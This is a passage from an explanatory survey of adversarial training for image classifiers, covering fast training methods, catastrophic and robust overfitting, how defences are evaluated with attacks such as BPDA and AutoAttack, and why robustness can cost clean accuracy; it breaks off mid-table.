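Shafahi and colleagues reduced training time by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Their "free" method updates the weights and the perturbation together. It repeats each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor. With eight repeats, the CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train, about as long as an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy was 85.96%, compared with 87.25% for the 7-step PGD network, and its robust accuracy was 46.33%, compared with 45.53%.

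Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM but started from a random perturbation and took a step of 10/255, slightly larger than the budget of 8/255, then clipped the result to that budget. They also borrowed general techniques from a speed competition, including lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. All the methods in the table use those techniques.

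| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |

Wong and colleagues describe fast training as being as effective as PGD training, but in their table PGD's robust accuracy is 4.6 points higher. Fast training's advantage is clearest at a lower target of 45% robust accuracy, which it reached in about 6 minutes, compared with 17 for PGD using the same techniques. The original 2017 code took 4,966 minutes on the team's hardware, so most of the speed-up came from general techniques and a different network, which PGD could also have used.

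### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with FGSM becomes moderately robust, then suddenly loses all resistance to PGD. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so testing only with FGSM would have made the network seem twice as robust.

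They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the pixel gradient at an image and the gradient at a copy with a small random perturbation. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. The gradient at the image no longer described the loss even a few pixel steps away, much as Tramèr and colleagues' account would predict.

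Deep networks are too complicated to show where this comes from, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start helps mainly by making the training perturbations smaller, rather than more varied as Wong and colleagues had thought. A random start with a step of 10/255 gives perturbations about as long as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. When they trained with that shorter step and no randomness, stopping before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35%, against 45.60% with the random start. The random start raised the largest safe budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust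 accuracy was zero again. Even below that limit, it may only postpone the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a delay from the 20th pass to the 70th.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse with GradAlign, which adds a penalty when the two gradients point in different directions. It worked at budgets up to 32/255 but made FGSM training about three times slower. Since FGSM training already takes about twice as long as ordinary training, training with GradAlign takes roughly six times as long, not far below the eight times for 7-step PGD.

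Many remedies that require less computation have followed. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several and finds that they don't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as the baseline for judging whether a new method overcomes the problem.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a slower problem of its own. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving, or at least holds steady, as training goes on. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, even while the network keeps getting better on attacked training images. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at its peak and at the end of training. (SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.)

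| Dataset | Budget | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. A smoother schedule gave a smoother curve with a lower peak.

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks. A defender can find the peak by setting aside 1,000 training images and measuring robust accuracy on them during training. In one test, this came within 0.2 percentage points of the robust accuracy at the best possible stopping point. Early stopping raised robust accuracy as much as several years of new methods had. It brought plain PGD training to 57.7%, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES, a later method that balances clean and robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues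 also tried standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights and training images with parts masked out. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, did significantly better than early stopping alone.

Robust overfitting is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting. It develops gradually and also affects PGD training, and the training attack works throughout. GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting for 200 passes through the data, but longer training still made the network slightly less robust.

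Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the decline to training images that a network can't learn robustly. They trained 60 networks of each design, using six training methods and ten random starts, and counted the images that all 60 got wrong at their peak. Of the 50,000 training images, the count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. Larger networks learn most of these images, so the images can't simply be faulty.

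In their account, a network that finds no robust pattern in such an image eventually memorizes its noise, and an attacker can exploit the network's reliance on that noise. They prove this for a two-layer network designed so that it can't detect the robust pattern. In Nakkiran's example with black and white squares, the network similarly became fragile only after it had memorized the wrong labels.

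In adversarial distillation, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a robust "teacher" network. The theory also explains why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. Lee and Chung find that this happens when the teacher is confident about images the student can't learn robustly, which pushes the student to memorize them. Teachers that are unsure about those images produce more robust students.

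### What changes inside the model

The pixel gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like noise to a person. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up much better with features people notice, such as edges. The researchers reason that people already ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them should rely on more of the features people use.

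Attacks on these networks also look different. Editing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for "cat" usually produces a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained network, the image starts to look like a cat. This effect isn't specific to PGD training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also saw it with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label.

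Robustness and perceptually meaningful gradients seem to promote each other. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have meaningful gradients, which made them significantly more robust. But meaningful gradients are poor evidence of strong robustness, because *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) obtained them by training with a small perturbation budget, which gave little robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) suggests that gradients become meaningful when a model is more robust to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that turn it into another realistic image.

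Robust features can also be useful for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reused ordinary and robust ImageNet networks on 12 other image collections. This is called transfer learning and is unrelated to the transfer of attacks. When they kept the network fixed and trained only a new final layer, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on each of the 12, though some differences were tiny. On CIFAR-100, the robust networks scored 81.16% and the ordinary ones 60.08%. When they retrained the whole network, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrank to 3 points, and several other collections showed no clear difference.

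These gains came despite much lower accuracy on ImageNet itself. One network design scored 73.66% there after ordinary training and 56.78% after robust training. When retrained on CIFAR-10, the robust version scored 97.27% and the ordinary version 96.08%.

The best training budget varied widely between datasets. An ℓ2 budget of 3 worked best for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, while budgets about a tenth as large worked best for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suggest that a large budget discards fine detail, which matters little for tiny CIFAR images enlarged to ImageNet size but a lot for telling similar aircraft apart. The differences between datasets largely disappeared when they first shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which supports this explanation.

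### Fine-tuning larger models

Training a large model from scratch on attacked images takes a lot of compute, so recent work often starts from a pretrained model. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B on PGD examples. ViT-B is a vision transformer with 85 million weights, which makes it larger than most networks in adversarial training research. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

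| Weights trained | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 96.26% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All 85.2 million | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% |
| LoRA, 4.7 million added | 79.51% | 41.58% | 38.63% |
| Selected 3.1 million | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% |

LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models using fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The last row shows the new method, which measures how strongly each weight responds to attacked images and trains only the weights that respond most. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, LoRA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.89%, compared with 14.34% for the new method and 14.92% for full training.

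Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on a small part of the network. When they set the most responsive 5% of weights in the fully trained model to zero, accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the model relies heavily on those weights to classify unmodified images too.

The selective method needs about 15% less memory than full training but takes just as long, because it still computes every gradient. The pretrained transformer's accuracy under 20-step PGD is 43.60%, slightly below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a convolutional network in 2017, so pretraining and a newer design are not enough by themselves to make a classifier much more robust.

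### Why protection ends at the chosen threat model

Adversarial training uses perturbations from only one set, such as changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and its objective does not penalize high loss outside that set. Two linear classifiers show how robustness under one norm can come with weakness under another. The first is the dog-and-cat classifier from the FGSM example. Both classifiers give a photograph of a dog a score of 0.5, so a drop of more than 0.5 changes the label.

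| Weights | Largest drop, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Largest drop, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 10 weights of size 1, the rest zero | 0.31 | 1.58 |

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every input value by up to ε, so the damage is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. An ℓ2 attacker can only make changes whose overall length is at most ε, and does best by changing the values with the largest weights most, so the damage is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A classifier with many small weights therefore resists ℓ2 attacks better than one with ten large weights, but is more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours a few large weights, which makes ℓ2 attacks easier.

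The size of the budget, ε, matters for a similar reason. In both classifiers, doubling ε doubles the damage, and training does not reward a margin beyond the training budget. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other budgets, accuracy was the same or better at smaller ones, but the digit network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed the 0.3 used in training.

Adversarial training can give some protection against kinds of attack it didn't include. The same digit network also held up well against ℓ2 attacks, though Mądry and colleagues tested this only with PGD, and a different attack might have found more errors. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the stronger guarantees available for MNIST don't extend to kinds of attack left out of training.

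Photographs can also change in ways that neither norm measures well. Rotating an image a few degrees changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255 but hardly changes what a person sees. Tsipras and colleagues write that the right set of perturbations depends on the application. For a camera that reads road signs, the set would have to include stickers, and a defender would have to train on them directly.

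## Measuring robustness and its cost in accuracy

A network's robust accuracy depends on the attack that researchers use to measure it. Testing only with FGSM can make a defenceless network look robust. PGD can also mislead, because it follows the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the network harder to fool. Researchers who miss this overestimate how much robustness a defence adds, and so underestimate how much accuracy a network loses to reach that level of robustness.

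### Defences that only hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The original papers had tested all nine against attackers who had the network's weights, but none offered a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partly, while keeping to each original paper's threat model.

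Some defences include a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Changing a value from 0.52 to 0.54 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing it from 0.52 to 0.56 raises the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so an attacker who knows which way to change the pixels can still fool the network. Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to find that direction. The attacker runs the real defence to get the output, but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function. For rounding, that function can simply return its input.

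Other defences change the image or the network at random, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, as in expectation over transformation. A few defences pass the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. BPDA also works against these defences.

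The table shows four of the broken defences. (For random resizing, the 32.8% counts only images that the network classified correctly without an attack.)

| Defence | Test images | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
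| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding seemed to work even better with adversarial training, with 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so it never learned to resist strong perturbations.

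Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks did not lower its accuracy below the figure reported in the original paper.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs. Each is a result that should not occur if the attacks are working properly:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
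- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

The thermometer paper's results showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

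Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network, because a defence can obfuscate gradients without producing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

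### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Breaking a defence by hand takes time and skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test, AutoAttack, that anyone can run without adjusting its settings. They had found two common reasons PGD fails, even against defences not designed to hide gradients.

One weakness of standard projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD instead starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. After halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

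An attack can also fail because of its loss function. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 9 and the next two classes 7 and 4. The correct class's probability is about 88%, and the loss has a slope the attack can follow. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but the slope rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein therefore divide the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This gives 2/5 = 0.4 whether or not the scores are multiplied by 100, and the attack tries to push it below zero.

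The choice of the attack's loss function can greatly change measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss, but 41.16% with the new loss and the same budget.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn:

1. Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss, for 100 steps, accepting any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
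3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks matters because each does badly on some networks. On one network, for example, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to about 20%.

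Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Robust accuracy fell much less for networks with plain adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network dropped from 47.04% to 44.04%, and Rice and colleagues' from 58% to 53.42%.

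On CIFAR-10, the networks whose robust accuracy fell most under AutoAttack included those that had appeared to avoid the accuracy cost. Of the 25 networks tested at 8/255, seven had a clean accuracy of about 90% or more, and AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of each by 15 to 40 points. One of them had a clean accuracy of 92.82% and a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, which AutoAttack lowered to 26.93%.

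### How RobustBench ranks models

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard on this test. They run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, then rank the model by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, including adaptive attacks, which other researchers designed for that particular model.

The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't measure reliably: classifiers whose gradients are zero by design, those whose outputs are randomized, and those that run an optimization for every image. It also flags a result as doubtful if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this flag because of a network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack had lowered it to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

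Adaptive attacks still change the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a step added to a network after adversarial training, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It seemed to improve three of the most robust networks until someone attacked them with Auto-PGD, using BPDA to get a usable gradient through the added step. The table compares robust accuracies from RobustBench at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

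| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The first number in each name is roughly the number of layers, and the second is how many times wider the layers are than in a basic design. All three networks turned out slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it. As of April 2026, WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse therefore led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 leader on RobustBench had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

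The leaderboard doesn't include every strong model. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a network with a billion weights reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget. The most robust ImageNet network that RobustBench supplied to VanillaBench scored 62.12%.

AutoAttack's figures are also only upper bounds, and stronger attacks keep appearing. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This attack targets networks in which the gradient of one part of the loss dominates the rest. Talluri also reports that training with TRADES can hide gradients under some settings, and that defences that clean images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly. Wang (2026), who proposes classifying images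 by their distance from typical examples, warns that standard gradient attacks fail against the new layer and provides a special test that uses substitute models.

A proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so no future attack within the same perturbation budget can lower the figure by more than 0.4 percentage points. But the network's accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%.

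### The loss depends on the baseline

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not what an ordinary model would have scored. In VanillaBench, Bunzel added that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Ordinary model used for comparison | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
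|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published | 12.0 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Median published | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| Same or similar architecture | 7.6 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Same architecture only | 7.9 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| Models in the last comparison | 41 of 98 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 38 | 30 of 30 |

(Some captions in the paper contradict its tables. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.)

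The best published model is the right comparison for someone choosing a classifier today, who could use that model instead. It is a poor measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because it also differs from the adversarially trained model in design, size and training data. The best ImageNet model, CoCa, was trained on images paired with text, which gave it far more data than the ImageNet training set. Yet VanillaBench's best scores stay the same when models labelled as using extra data are excluded, though Bunzel concedes that the label may be unreliable.

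When the models compared have the same architecture, the average loss falls to between 4.0 and 14.0 points, though it still depends on the training recipe. VanillaBench uses 96.0% as the clean accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network of that design at 94.78%. One robust WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.44%, so its loss is 3.6 points by the first baseline and 2.3 by the second.

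On ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from the first published version of each network and left out later versions with better training recipes. If the robust networks used newer recipes, the comparison understates their loss of accuracy. This may also explain why one robust ImageNet network appears to score 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. A few of the 30 robust networks also have modified first layers, so their architectures don't exactly match those of their ordinary counterparts.

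#### What the substitute baselines weaken

For 94 of the 186 models, including most of the leaders, Bunzel found no accuracy figure for the exact architecture after ordinary training and used one from a related architecture. For example, the baseline for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 is the 95.34% accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. A larger network would probably do somewhat better after ordinary training, in which case the leaders lose more accuracy than VanillaBench calculates.

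Bunzel's CIFAR-100 comparison seems to contain a mistake in the opposite direction. Bunzel reports that the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. This is exactly the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The largest loss in the CIFAR-100 comparison, 34.48 points for a network with 60.86% clean accuracy, implies the same baseline. That baseline is very unlikely to be a CIFAR-100 result for this design, because the best published model of any kind reaches 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75%. Against 80.75%, the most robust model would lose 5.6 points instead of 20.2.

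This probably explains why the substitutes raise the average loss on CIFAR-100 from 14.0 to 17.5 points but lower it slightly on CIFAR-10. The exact matches avoid the problem, but there are only ten, and they leave out the WideResNet-70-16 networks at the top of the leaderboard. The 14.0-point average is therefore fair for those ten but a weak guide to how much accuracy the best robust models lose.

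The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. Bunzel compares the average clean accuracy of each year's robust models with the accuracy of the best ordinary model published by then. On ImageNet, the gap fell from 25.0 percentage points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 12.4 to 8.1.

### What the loss means in 10,000 images

VanillaBench's most robust CIFAR-10 model is the WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, which has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table compares it with the best ordinary model, using counts out of the 10,000 test images. None of the sources reports an attack on that ordinary model, so the zero in the table is the result for RobustBench's ordinarily trained network.

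| | Best ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no attack | 9,950 | 9,360 |
| Wrong, no attack | 50 | 640 |
| Correct under AutoAttack | About 0 | 7,528 |
| Correct under the adaptive attack | – | 7,310 |

Without an attack, the robust model makes 590 more mistakes than the ordinary one. This lowers accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and makes the total number of mistakes almost 13 times as high. An attacker with full knowledge of the robust model can make it misclassify 2,050 images that it would otherwise classify correctly, but it still gets more than 7,000 right.

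Whether the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how often attacks happen. If every mistake matters equally and the attacker always has full access, the robust model makes fewer mistakes once more than about 7.5% of images are attacked. Compared with an ordinary model that has 96% clean accuracy, the threshold is about 3.2%. For a system that attackers rarely target, the choice of baseline could determine whether adversarial training is worthwhile.

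### Larger budgets cost more

The loss in accuracy must grow with ε, as the two ends of the range show. At ε = 0, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training, so it loses no accuracy. At an ℓ∞ budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same plain grey square. A classifier has to give that square one label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%, and training on such attacks provides little information for telling the classes apart.

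The VanillaBench results fit this pattern. The average loss on CIFAR-10 is about half as large for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 as for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows much longer perturbations. Croce and Hein's results include three teams that trained networks for both budgets:

| Team | Clean accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Clean accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.83% | 87.03% |
| B | 88.67% | 85.34% |
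| C | 88.02% | 84.36% |

Each team's network was 3.3 to 3.8 points less accurate with the ℓ∞ budget. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of ε, because the norm changes along with the size of the budget and the two networks in a pair may differ in design. A cleaner test would be to train one design repeatedly, changing only ε.

### Some classes lose more than others

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and the best ordinary model makes 50 mistakes in total, so its accuracy is at least 95% in every class. The robust model's 640 mistakes could be spread evenly, at 64 per class, or half of them could fall in one class and reduce accuracy in that class to 68%.

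Croce and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of the ℓ∞ networks on RobustBench varied widely between classes. Classes with low clean accuracy generally had low robust accuracy too. The deer class stood out because its accuracy dropped markedly under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks. Croce and colleagues suggest that the features networks use to recognize deer may be especially sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations.

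To measure the unevenness, they divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by the average. If two classes have robust accuracies of 80% and 40%, the average is 60%, the standard deviation is 20 points, and the ratio is 0.33. With 90% and 70%, the ratio is 0.125. More robust networks generally had lower ratios, so better training tended to help the weak classes as well. But among networks with an average of around 57%, some training methods produced noticeably more uneven results than others. A developer choosing by leaderboard rank would not see this difference. In a network that reads signs, one type of sign could be much easier to attack than the rest.

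Robust networks also tend to have confidence scores that are too low. Croce and colleagues measured the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 4% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but averaged 21% for the ℓ∞ robust ones, and reached 70% for one. Rescaling the scores after training removed much of the difference without changing any predicted labels. For most ℓ∞ robust networks, low confidence was also a less reliable sign that an image, such as a house number, belonged to none of the ten classes. A system that hands doubtful images to a person would therefore need new confidence thresholds after adversarial training, even if the loss in clean accuracy were small.

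## Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues measured how the loss of clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. They repeatedly trained the same network design on CIFAR-10, changing only the ℓ∞ budget.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

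Adding clean images to adversarial training recovers only part of the lost accuracy on clean images. When half of each batch was clean, the network trained with perturbations of up to 8/255 reached 84.72% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is avoidable. It might come from the images themselves, or from too little training data, too simple a classifier or a poor training method.

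### A task with an unavoidable loss

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which could stand for dog and cat. The classifier receives two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, which equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- A large number d of weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1.

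Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. This mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 moves the mean of that average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift can reduce the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change.

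| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The weak features are an extreme case of what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. A classifier could also combine the two kinds, but Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every possible classifier. If the attacker's ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η,

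clean accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

If the strong feature matches the label with probability p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the error rate on clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

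The proof relies on the attacker's ability to make a dog's weak features look exactly like a cat's. An attacked dog whose strong feature still indicates "dog" then looks identical to a clean cat whose strong feature is wrong, so no classifier can label both correctly. Clean images with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of all clean images. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of them, so it must label at least four-fifths according to their weak features. It must then do the same for at least four-fifths of the attacked images whose strong feature is right, which means mislabelling them. It can therefore label at most a fifth of these attacked images correctly. Since they make up 95% of all attacked images, that is at most 19% of the total.

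Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the weak features in this task are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 here), ordinary training gives a linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead finds the robust solution, which gives every weak feature a weight of zero and reaches 95% on both measures.

Roughly speaking, a feature helps a linear classifier under attack only if its average agreement with the label is larger than ε. If real images contain features of many different strengths, a larger budget rules out more of them, which would explain why clean accuracy falls gradually in the CIFAR-10 table. Tsipras and colleagues saw this threshold in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. After adversarial training, it ignored every pixel below a certain correlation with the label. Its accuracy on clean training images fell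 from 98.4% to 94.1%, and its accuracy on attacked ones rose from 13.7% to 76.1%. (The paper's test figures must contain an error, because they put this classifier's accuracy under attack above its clean accuracy.)

### What the task leaves out

The loss in this task depends on two assumptions: the strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the attacker's budget is large enough. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack, more often than the strong feature is. More data wouldn't remove the loss, since the theorem holds even for a classifier that knows the exact distributions.

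The most doubtful assumption, when applied to photographs, is that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. People seem to be a counterexample, because they recognize images correctly despite small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's models may get some of their accuracy from brittle features and would lose that accuracy in robust training.

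*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside one special case, adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount on another artificial task, even with unlimited data.

### Are real images far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classification has no built-in trade-off between the two. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels. If this distance is more than twice the amount by which an attacker may change each pixel, the attacker can't make two such images identical. The table uses pixel values from 0 to 1 and leaves out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

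| Dataset | Twice the budget | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
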